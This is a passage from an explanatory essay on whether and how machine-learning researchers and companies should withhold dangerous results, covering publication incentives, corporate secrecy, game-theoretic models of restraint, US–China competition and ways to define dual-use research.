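Preprints also encourage machine-learning researchers to publish fast. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated a paper before a journal published it, whereas machine-learning researchers routinely post theirs on arXiv. Posting gives them a public date at once and protects them from being scooped during peer review. That protection gives them a reason to post as soon as they have a result, before anyone outside the team has considered whether it is dangerous.

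Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 for a doctoral thesis at Oxford, and found several other reasons to publish. Papers at the main conferences bring status, and employers often ask for papers at specific conferences in job advertisements. Companies and universities sometimes consider these papers when deciding on promotions.

Researchers also expect each other to release the code and the trained model, because other scientists need the model to check the results and no description of it is as complete. Shevlane wrote that this gives AI systems a kind of "diplomatic immunity" when they leave the laboratory, because people at first treat them as scientific knowledge rather than hazardous machines. A researcher who withholds a model for safety may lose the race and also look like a bad scientist, as OpenAI did to many academics in 2019.

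### Publishing as part of the pay

A company gains less than a university from giving its results away, but it has to hire people who have spent years learning to value publication. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers each biologist received and found that companies that let their scientists publish offered lower pay. Comparing offers made to different people would have been misleading, because the best scientists can demand both high pay and the freedom to publish.

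Stern considered two reasons why a company might let its scientists publish. Scientists may like publishing and accept less money to do it. Or publishing may be a "ticket of admission" to the scientific community, which helps the company hear about useful discoveries earlier. That second benefit would let the company pay more, so the lower pay in job offers that allowed publishing suggests that scientists had a strong preference for it.

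The desire to publish varies from person to person. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists who considered industry jobs that either allowed or restricted publishing. Some would give up publishing without extra pay, while others wanted a large rise in salary. People who valued papers mainly as a way to get jobs wanted less compensation than people who hoped to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more, so companies that restrict publishing have to pay the most extra to hire the scientists they most want.

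Apple had a reputation for secrecy, but it changed its policy while Google and Facebook were recruiting well-known academics and letting them publish. In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had recently become Apple's director of AI research, told an audience at NeurIPS that the company would let its researchers publish too. A first paper, on how to train programs on artificial images, followed within weeks and won a best-paper award at a leading computer-vision conference in 2017. Publishing it carried little commercial risk because it revealed little about the next iPhone to competitors.

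A company whose product is the model itself has more to lose from publishing. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) analyses disclosure as something a company and its scientists bargain over. The bargain can change when a paper becomes more useful to competitors, or when the company can offer its scientists something other than publication. Leading AI companies can now offer very high pay and far more computing power than a university, which probably makes it easier for them to restrict publication without losing staff.

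### When companies stop

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 was an early sign of the change. The report included the model's test scores and a long account of its safety testing, but left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power, the training data and the training method. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, said in an interview that competition was then a more important reason for these omissions than safety.

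Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had published more freely. Its best-known scientific project, AlphaFold, predicts the structures of proteins. Two DeepMind scientists shared a Nobel Prize for that work in 2024, and more than two million researchers have used the program. But in April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder to protect its lead (summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and had to wait six months before publishing certain papers, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

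DeepMind reportedly held back some papers that were embarrassing rather than dangerous. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions research in which Google's models did badly and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

Staff who leave a company also take knowledge with them. DeepMind barred some departing staff from joining a competitor for up to a year, while continuing to pay them, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, again citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in the year to July 2026 Google moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work as part of a wider change in research strategy. The moves may leave fewer people working on the kind of project that DeepMind used to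 share, even though they don't ban anyone from publishing.

Other companies have also become more secretive. Researchers at Stanford and three other universities score AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Part of that fall may come from changes in the scoring and the addition of four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But some companies' scores fell sharply, including Meta's, which went from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the training code, number of parameters, amount of data or training time for several of their largest systems.

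Competition does not force every company to withhold details. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and gave outsiders enough detail to reconstruct its training data. The researchers concluded that a company's transparency depended mainly on how much it cared about being transparent.

### Secrecy about risks

Companies have also been slow to publish information that would help outsiders judge the dangers of their models. In 2024 Google and other companies promised at an international summit to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Three weeks later it published a simplified six-page one, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The delay might reflect haste rather than secrecy,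 but people were using the model before they could read about its risks.

Companies still publish safety research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers that five leading companies and six universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and shaping their behaviour before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using them. This fits a commercial motive, since research on harm from a product already on sale could hurt the company that sells it. But a count of published papers can't show whether the companies suppressed such research or never did it.

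In November 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that DeepMind staff were asking Google to release them from a contract clause that forbids them to criticise the company, even after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens had joined an internal discussion about it. One employee told the *Post* that the public deserved to know about possible harms and often had no other way to find out.

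Google said that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. If Google never intends to enforce the clause, it would lose little by removing it from the old contracts too.

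The clause covers criticism of the company, not scientific papers, but it adds to the effect of the publication policy. A researcher who does not get approval for a paper on a model's failings might otherwise describe the problem in a talk or to a journalist, and the clause discourages that too.

### Does commercial secrecy make a safety norm easier?

These cases show that companies can delay papers or leave out the methods and still attract researchers. So the desire to publish first and recruit researchers cannot fully explain why AI lacks a binding rule on dangerous results. Safety was the main stated reason for OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 and for the secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, but most of the lasting restrictions protect a commercial lead.

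Commercial secrecy might still make a safety norm easier to adopt. A company that already requires several approvals for a paper could add a check for danger with little extra work. Its researchers are used to waiting, and its managers know roughly how long a wait the researchers will tolerate.

Protecting profits and protecting the public often require keeping different things secret. Suppose a company discovers a cheaper way to train models and also finds that its chatbot gives useful advice on making poisons. Its commercial interest is to hide the training method and say little about the chatbot's flaw. A safety norm would require it to warn other developers, whose chatbots may have the same flaw. There could be both commercial and safety reasons to hide the training method, since cheaper training might also help someone build a dangerous model.

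Meta released Llama 4's parameters for anyone to download but did not publish a technical report. If a model released this way turned out to be dangerous, the company would have given away the parameters, which could do harm, while withholding information that might help others understand the model.

Commercial secrecy also makes it harder for the rest of the field to accept restraint. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who heads the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, responded to DeepMind's restrictions by urging AI companies to commit more firmly to openness. She told The Next Web that smaller research communities could set themselves apart from the American giants by collaborating. Researchers who see openness as setting them apart from the big companies are unlikely to welcome a request to withhold anything, particularly from one of those companies.

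Secrecy for profit probably makes it easier for a company to restrain its own staff but harder for the field to agree on a common rule. Each company also keeps most of its policy private, so others cannot copy the good parts.

### Protecting credit while a result stays secret

Researchers would have less reason to hurry if they could hold back a dangerous result and still prove later that they had it first. Breit's committee arranged this for physicists in 1940. The French physicists Joliot, Halban and Kowarski had used another method in October 1939, leaving a sealed note on chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences, which opened it ten years later.

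Researchers no longer need an academy or a journal for this. They can run a paper through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and post the string online. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the string, but anyone who later receives the paper can check that it produces the same string.

A dated record lets a second team prove that it worked independently, which Dasgupta and David objected it could not do. But such proof may not be enough, as the Protein Data Bank shows. Every scooped team in Hill and Stein's main sample had a dated record of its own work, because it had deposited its structure before the winner's became public. These teams still lost a fifth of their citations on average. The Leiden team had even collected its data seven months before the Irvine team.

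Journals caused most of this loss. Among papers in the same journal, the difference in citations was only about 4%, but top journals rarely accepted a paper if a rival's had appeared before its authors submitted it. Editors could therefore do a lot to protect researchers who wait. Some journals, including those of PLOS and eLife, now offer "scoop protection", meaning they will still consider a paper for some time after a competitor's appears. Leonid Tiokhin of Eindhoven University of Technology, who modelled the effects with colleagues, said in Lab Manager's *How to Foster Innovation in Science* that this protection reduces the temptation to rush but is "no panacea".

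A machine-learning conference could make a similar promise and judge a sealed paper by the date it was deposited. This would work better for delays of months than for delays of years, because few people want to read about a method the field has already overtaken.

Even a reliable promise of future credit would not help a doctoral student who needs a job this year. Hiring committees cannot judge a paper they cannot read, and showing it to each of them in confidence would spread the dangerous result. Other scientists cannot check a sealed paper for errors or build on it. With hash functions, someone can also cheat easily by posting the hashes of many different guesses and later revealing only the correct one.

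A deposit scheme would also need an independent reviewer to read each paper at the start and confirm that it was dangerous. Otherwise, a company could hide a profitable method in a sealed paper for two years and still receive full scientific credit from a conference.

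## Does it help if one laboratory or one country holds back?

A researcher who withholds a dangerous paper usually delays the result for some time, and the value of that delay depends on what other people can do with it. Critics of restraint consider holding back alone pointless because another group may publish the same result a month later. A longer delay needs agreement between rivals, which AI companies and governments had only begun to discuss in 2026.

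### How long a delay lasts

Suppose a laboratory withholds a result while five rivals work towards it, and each rival has a 10% chance of publishing it in any given month. The chance that none of them publishes in a month is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. The average delay is 1 divided by 0.41, or about 2.4 months. With *n* rivals, each with a monthly chance *q*, the formula is:

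average delay in months = 1 / (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

| Rivals, each with a 10% chance per month | Chance that someone publishes in a month | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 months |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 months |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 months |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 months |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 months |

Persuading one of five rivals to hold back as well adds only about two weeks to the delay, while persuading one of two adds nearly five months. So an agreement that covers half the field achieves little, and most of the benefit comes from the last few to join.

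The formula assumes that rivals work independently and that their chances stay the same. In practice, rivals read the same papers, so their chances tend to rise together as the field gets closer to a result. They also learn that a result is possible when a laboratory announces that it has one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Both effects shorten the delay.

A delay of 2.4 months, or about 73 days, is longer than the CERT Coordination Center's usual 45-day deadline for fixing a software flaw but shorter than Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Delaying publication of a flaw can therefore give defenders time to write a patch, even with five rivals close behind.

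Many harmful uses of AI cannot be prevented with a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people trust a familiar voice, and ten weeks' notice would not change that habit. A delay would prevent such frauds during those weeks but do little about later ones.

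Withholding knowledge can keep it from others even when a powerful adversary already has it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who could use a result but could not have discovered it. A small gang of fraudsters, for example, has to wait for someone to publish a method that a foreign intelligence service may find by itself.

Even if no rival acts, a laboratory can lose control of its work through a leak. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before releasing the model's parameters. The parameters leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

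### Two students and GPT-2

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it relied on the model being hard to rebuild. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models, rebuilt it to show that this was not difficult.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the students copied OpenAI's model. Two cautious partial releases made the copy easier to build. The students adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model whose makers had withheld its largest version for a time, and used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. OpenAI had kept its dataset private, so the students collected their own from the same kind of source, web pages that Reddit users recommended. Google provided the cloud computing for training, worth about $50,000. The finished model predicted text about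 as well as OpenAI's on most test datasets.

The students released their model in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and more than two months before OpenAI released its own full-size model. Earlier that month, OpenAI had written that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet released a full-size model.

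Other researchers persuaded at least one person, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, not to publish his own copy of GPT-2, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI may have missed a chance to persuade Gokaslan and Cohen too, since they had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team with technical questions, without success. But they also had a principled reason to publish. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting fake text.

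Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that staged release was not very useful for work so easy to copy, but might set a precedent for later projects. That seems fair. OpenAI gained six months, which is more than the critics implied, but it could not make the work secret again. The students also published their dataset, and four years later people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

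### Why two laboratories both publish

Suppose laboratories A and B have found the same dangerous result, and each must decide what to do without knowing the other's choice. The points in this table stand for everything a laboratory cares about, including credit, money and avoiding harm.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A publishes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

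If B withholds, A gets 4 points by publishing and 3 by withholding. If B publishes, A gets 1 by publishing and 0 by withholding. A does better by publishing either way, and so does B. Both therefore publish and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each if both had withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of a collective action problem.

Suppose a penalty cuts the reward for publishing alone from 4 to 2. If A expects B to withhold, A now does better by withholding too, which earns 3 rather than 2. If A expects B to publish, A still does better by publishing, which earns 1 rather than 0. Joint restraint is now stable because neither laboratory gains by breaking it alone, but joint publication is also stable for the same reason.

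Which of the two happens depends on trust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a formula for how much trust cooperation requires. If *p* is the probability that the other laboratory withholds, then with the penalty in place A should withhold when:

3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is more than one half. With the original reward of 4, no value of *p* is high enough. More laboratories make the condition harder to meet. If A has five rivals and one publication is enough to spoil the agreement, each rival must be about 87% likely to withhold for there to be an even chance that all five do.

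With a broader penalty, the laboratories don't need to trust each other. If a laboratory loses two points for publishing even when the other has published too, joint publication is worth −1 to each, and withholding is the better choice whatever the other does. A law or a funder's rule can impose this penalty, but a promise between two companies usually can't, because each will feel free to publish once the other has.

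Laboratories also deal with each other repeatedly. In the original game, a laboratory that publishes alone gains one extra point in that round, but it loses two points in every later round if the other laboratory stops cooperating. Askell and colleagues think this makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single game. They add that very rapid progress weakens the effect, because a company that expects one breakthrough to settle the race has little reason to worry about later rounds.

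The points are invented, and the real payoffs may be different for some laboratories. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their cryptographic findings secret, although no law required it. Perhaps they expected public blame or trouble with the government, or did not want to cause harm. Any of these reasons would make publishing alone worth less than 4 points.

### The unilateralist's curse

Laboratories that care only about the public good can still publish too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose ten groups each hold a result that would do more harm than good if anyone published it, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging this. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one group publishes and undoes the restraint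 of the others. For *N* groups that each have a chance *p* of error, the chance of publication is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With fifty groups and the same 5% chance of error, it is about 92%.

The problem in this example is that the most optimistic group decides for everyone, even though no group is selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

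Bostrom and colleagues cite *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb as a possible case of one group publishing what others had kept secret. They write that probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all four kept it secret, until the magazine's staff worked out the mechanism and decided that the public should know. GPT-2 looks similar, since several groups held back and students at Brown did not. But the full model caused little visible harm, so the students may have judged correctly.

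The paper's remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their reasoning, allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic of the group, or accept a majority vote. If the ten groups voted and made independent errors, a majority would wrongly choose to publish in fewer than three votes per million. Real groups would do much worse, because researchers with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Holding a vote may also mean telling the voters about the research result, which could be the disclosure everyone wants to avoid.

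The curse also works in reverse when any one group can block a paper. If ten gatekeepers each had a veto and a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous, they would block about 40% of harmless papers. A rule that gave every funder, employer and conference a veto would therefore suppress a lot of good research.

Penalties work less well against the unilateralist's curse than in the two-laboratory game, because a group that sincerely believes its paper is harmless doesn't expect to be punished for publishing it unless someone else has already decided what counts as dangerous.

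Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, because much of what people now call progress came from mavericks. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars used to be too deferential, whereas science now rewards originality. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on their concession. The historical objection seems right for most research. It is weaker for a result that could do severe and lasting harm, because publishing it, unlike withholding it, cannot be undone.

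### How far behind is China?

A common version of the futility argument is that Chinese companies will publish even if American ones hold back. How much time American restraint could gain depends partly on how far behind the Chinese companies are.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of what models can do. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a related comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026.

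Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model up to then, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that only two models, both American, scored higher on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

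Other estimates give the gap as a percentage of test scores, and they disagree widely:

- 2.7% in Stanford's AI Index for 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026);
- 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, in Bloomberg Intelligence figures from ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026);
- about 3% in October, according to the state-run newspaper in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026);
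- about 28% in December, when the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

The December scores come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026). He noted that Artificial Analysis had added harder and less public tests in late October, and that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world before the change and twelfth after it. He thought the new tests revealed a real difference that older ones had missed. Even if he is right, much of the apparent jump from 3% to 28% comes from measuring different things, and a percentage does not show how many months a rival needs to catch up.

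Epoch AI's estimates suggest that if American companies withheld a capability that comes from building a stronger model, people might be able to download a model with a similar capability four to seven months later. That would be enough time to patch software but not to replace the world's encryption. Rivals could take much more or much less time to reproduce a particular discovery than to catch up in general test scores.

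The estimates may also understate what withholding could achieve, because they describe a period when followers could learn from the leaders. Qi wrote that American companies were now trying to limit this learning, which would force followers to rely more on their own methods, data and computing power. If the companies succeed, the gap should grow.

The number of rivals also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese developers. The three American companies might quickly reach an agreement, but the Chinese developers are unlikely to join voluntarily. The Chinese government could order them to, and it already bans people from publishing unpatched security flaws.

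### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, were mainly concerned with companies that neglect safety in order to move faster. But the five conditions they identified also apply to publication. Companies are more likely to cooperate if:

1. they trust each other to do the same;
2. they gain more when everyone cooperates;
3. they lose less if they cooperate and others do not;
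4. they gain less by breaking ranks;
5. they suffer more if nobody cooperates.

The fourth condition explains why close competitors find it hardest to hold back, since a small advantage could put either ahead. Joliot refused Szilard's pact in 1939 partly because of a lack of trust, the first condition. Protecting the credit of researchers who wait would help with the third condition.

Some of these conditions may be easier to meet than the two-laboratory game suggests. Askell and colleagues note that being first is not always an advantage, because later companies can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes. A pact on publication is also easier to police than a pact on research, because everyone can see a published paper or model. But outsiders could not tell whether a company was using what it had agreed not to publish.

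Other industries have had mixed results. The paper compares Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants. Observers generally think the nuclear scheme has worked better. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties, which fits the game's predictions about penalties and trust.

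Shevlane and Dafoe reject the futility argument. They think researchers should ignore the chance that somebody else will publish and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question is useful for writing a field-wide rule but less helpful to a laboratory deciding alone, which may withhold a result, lose the credit and see a rival publish it anyway.

### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

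In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. These calls concerned the pace of AI development, not publication, but they show how willing rivals are to hold back together.

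The companies' leaders talked as if they would prefer joint restraint to a race, which is the preference that the two-laboratory game assumes. Saying so is easy, however, and none of them stopped competing. In November Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Among other things, it would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A law would deal with the trust problem, because each company would know that its rivals also had to wait. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

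At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, as measured by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to game. Askell and colleagues had warned of this difficulty in 2019, writing that companies cannot tell whether a rival has broken a vague agreement. A promise not to publish a particular method is clearer than a promise not to build anything too capable, at least once the parties have agreed which method they mean.

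Competitors who agree to hold back may also break antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from colluding at their customers' expense, for example by fixing prices. On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked antitrust experts about an exemption, and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

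The suit does not establish that joint restraint is illegal, and companies that say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. But the threat of such cases gives company lawyers a reason to keep rivals from discussing the subject, which makes it harder for them to build trust. An agreement to withhold instructions for making a weapon would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to delay products, because ordinary customers would lose little. A company that withholds a paper on its own, or because a law requires it, has not made an agreement with its competitors.

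Governments can make agreements that companies cannot, but the United States and China have made little progress. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the dangers. Later in September, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

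A channel for reporting incidents could build some trust, because each side would learn whether the other reports its failures honestly. A pact on publication would be a more modest goal than a pact on military AI, since each government could see whether the other's laboratories were complying. But a government that agreed not to publish a code-breaking method could still use it for spying, and the other side would have no easy way to find out.

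## Can a rule say which machine-learning research it covers?

People bound by a law or a pact between companies have to know which results it covers. From 2012, American biologists could check a project against a list of agents and a list of effects. Nobody has produced such lists for machine learning. The usual explanation, which holds for many of the field's most important results, is that the methods are too general, since the same advance can improve both a cancer test and a tool for fraud. But some dangerous work is much more specific, and rules for it are easier to write.

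### General methods and specific uses

A rule that names Ebola virus is easy to apply because a laboratory either has the virus or does not. Experiments on the virus also mostly affect what people can do with Ebola and related viruses.

Machine learning has few such boundaries. Most models learn by gradient descent, in which a program measures how wrong the model's answers are and then adjusts each parameter a little to reduce the error:

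new value = old value − step size × slope

A program trains a model by slightly adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and it repeats this step many thousands of times. The procedure is the same whatever the model is for. The error could be a missed tumour on a scan or a poor imitation of someone's voice, so a method that halves the training time helps a hospital and a fraudster alike.

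In its 2021 white paper, the Partnership on AI contrasted a new gradient-descent technique with a system that predicts people's social and economic behaviour. It wrote that the technique is so far from any application that its possible consequences are "combinatorially many", whereas the system has a much narrower range of uses, many of them high-stakes. Similarly, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors in its checklist to point out that a better image generator could produce deepfakes, but does not require them to mention that a generic training algorithm could help people build deepfake models faster.

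This advice is sensible, because guessing at every possible use of an algorithm would help nobody. But it also means that the results with the widest effects get the least scrutiny.

Biology also has general methods, such as DNA sequencing, which can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. American policy does not regulate sequencing until a scientist proposes a dangerous experiment. Machine learning often has no later step at which officials could intervene, because someone with a better training method may need only data and rented computers to use it.

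### A drug-discovery model in reverse

A 2022 study showed how little it can take to turn a useful model into a dangerous one. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, uses machine learning to design drugs. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a talk on how people might misuse such technology. The company's researchers had never thought about misuse, even though they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

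Their model generated new molecules, favouring those predicted to work as drugs and penalising those predicted to be toxic. For the talk, they made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known nerve agents that were not in the training data, and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

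Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, said in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the authors withheld the details of their approach from the published paper, although peer reviewers could see them. Spiez Laboratory approved the manuscript before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months. The authors later briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Ekins still asked whether they should have published at all.

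Nobody made any of the molecules, so the study did not show that the new ones were toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review, points out that the study showed only how easily someone could redirect such a model. Margaret Kosal, a security scholar quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, said that making and handling even known chemical weapons takes advanced skills and materials, and that new ones would be harder still. Existing controls on chemical weapons would also be an obstacle, as The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) noted.

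### Four ways to draw the line

The drug-design model is a good test for any proposed rule because it was both useful and easy to misuse. A rule could try to identify such work by its application, what the model can do, how much computing power the work took, or what the researchers release.

NeurIPS judges research by its application when it refuses work whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. This rule is easy to apply because authors know their own goals. But it would allow the drug-design model, whose goal was medicine, and research that other people later use to cause harm. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, gives the example of psychologists who learned to predict personality from people's online behaviour. He says some of the methods that political campaigns used to manipulate voters in 2016 came from that field.

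A rule based on measured capability does not depend on anyone's intentions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards if a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. However, testers who ran the drug-design model as its makers intended would have seen it steer away from poisons, and would have found the danger only if they had thought of reversing that behavior. A capability test also needs a model to test, but the attack on the HAWK signature scheme that Anthropic published in July 2026 was a piece of mathematics that anyone could read and use.

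Computing power is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties. The drug-design model was far below this threshold. The threshold also goes out of date as methods improve. If someone finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations needs only 2 × 10²⁴ and falls below it. The paper explaining the method might report only small experiments, so the threshold would not cover the paper either.

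The remaining option is to restrict some kinds of release and leave others free. Hagendorff lists eight levels, ordered from least to most useful to a stranger: a bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program), a detailed paper, training data, a trained model, source code and a finished product. A rule might allow the first few and restrict the rest. NeurIPS similarly asks authors to add safeguards if they release data or models with a high risk of misuse.

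With the drug-design model, though, the idea was the dangerous part. Similar software was already freely available, so a skilled reader who learned that the reversal worked could try it without the company's code. A rule based on the type of release can also cover harmless work. The NeurIPS checklist gives pre-trained language models as an example of high-risk releases, yet a student's model may be far weaker than those anyone can already download.

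In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful AI models. A company would have needed permission to send its model's weights to certain countries, but the rule exempted published weights, so it did not restrict publication. The department announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

A rule that considers both a model's training compute and its subject matter can work better than one that considers only one of them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold made sense because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size, but the order's drafters had to decide in advance that biology was the subject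 to worry about.

### Attempts to define the whole category

Other proposals use several criteria at once. Hagendorff borrowed the term "forbidden knowledge" for results that are too sensitive or dangerous to share freely. He limited it to cases in which publication could have harmful consequences, machine learning is essential, and the technique already works. He suggested that reviewers consider:

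- how much harm could result, and to how many people;
- how soon it could happen;
- how easily people could get the knowledge and equipment;
- how much skill they would need;
- how easily anyone could foresee or notice the misuse.

These are reasonable questions, but Hagendorff did not explain how to combine the answers or how bad they must be to justify withholding a paper. It is also unclear whether some answers should count for or against publication. For example, more people can misuse a dangerous technique that is already easy to get, but one more paper about it makes little difference. Publication could matter more when the technique is hard to get, because it could reach people who can't yet misuse it.

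His examples also vary widely in seriousness. They include software that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs and a poker program whose makers released only pseudocode to protect online games. He did not want to restrict foundational research, because most of it has countless uses. He thought only very specific applied work, such as research on fake video, could reasonably be off limits, and that even that restriction would reduce scientific freedom.

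Two researchers at CEA, the French atomic energy commission, tried to adapt biology's categories directly. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, took the seven effects that the American biosecurity board had used to identify dangerous experiments and rewrote each one. Four of them show the method:

| Effect of a biology experiment | Version for language models |
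|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Helps people produce disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks |
| Weakens immunity or a vaccine | Develops faster than defences such as fact-checking |
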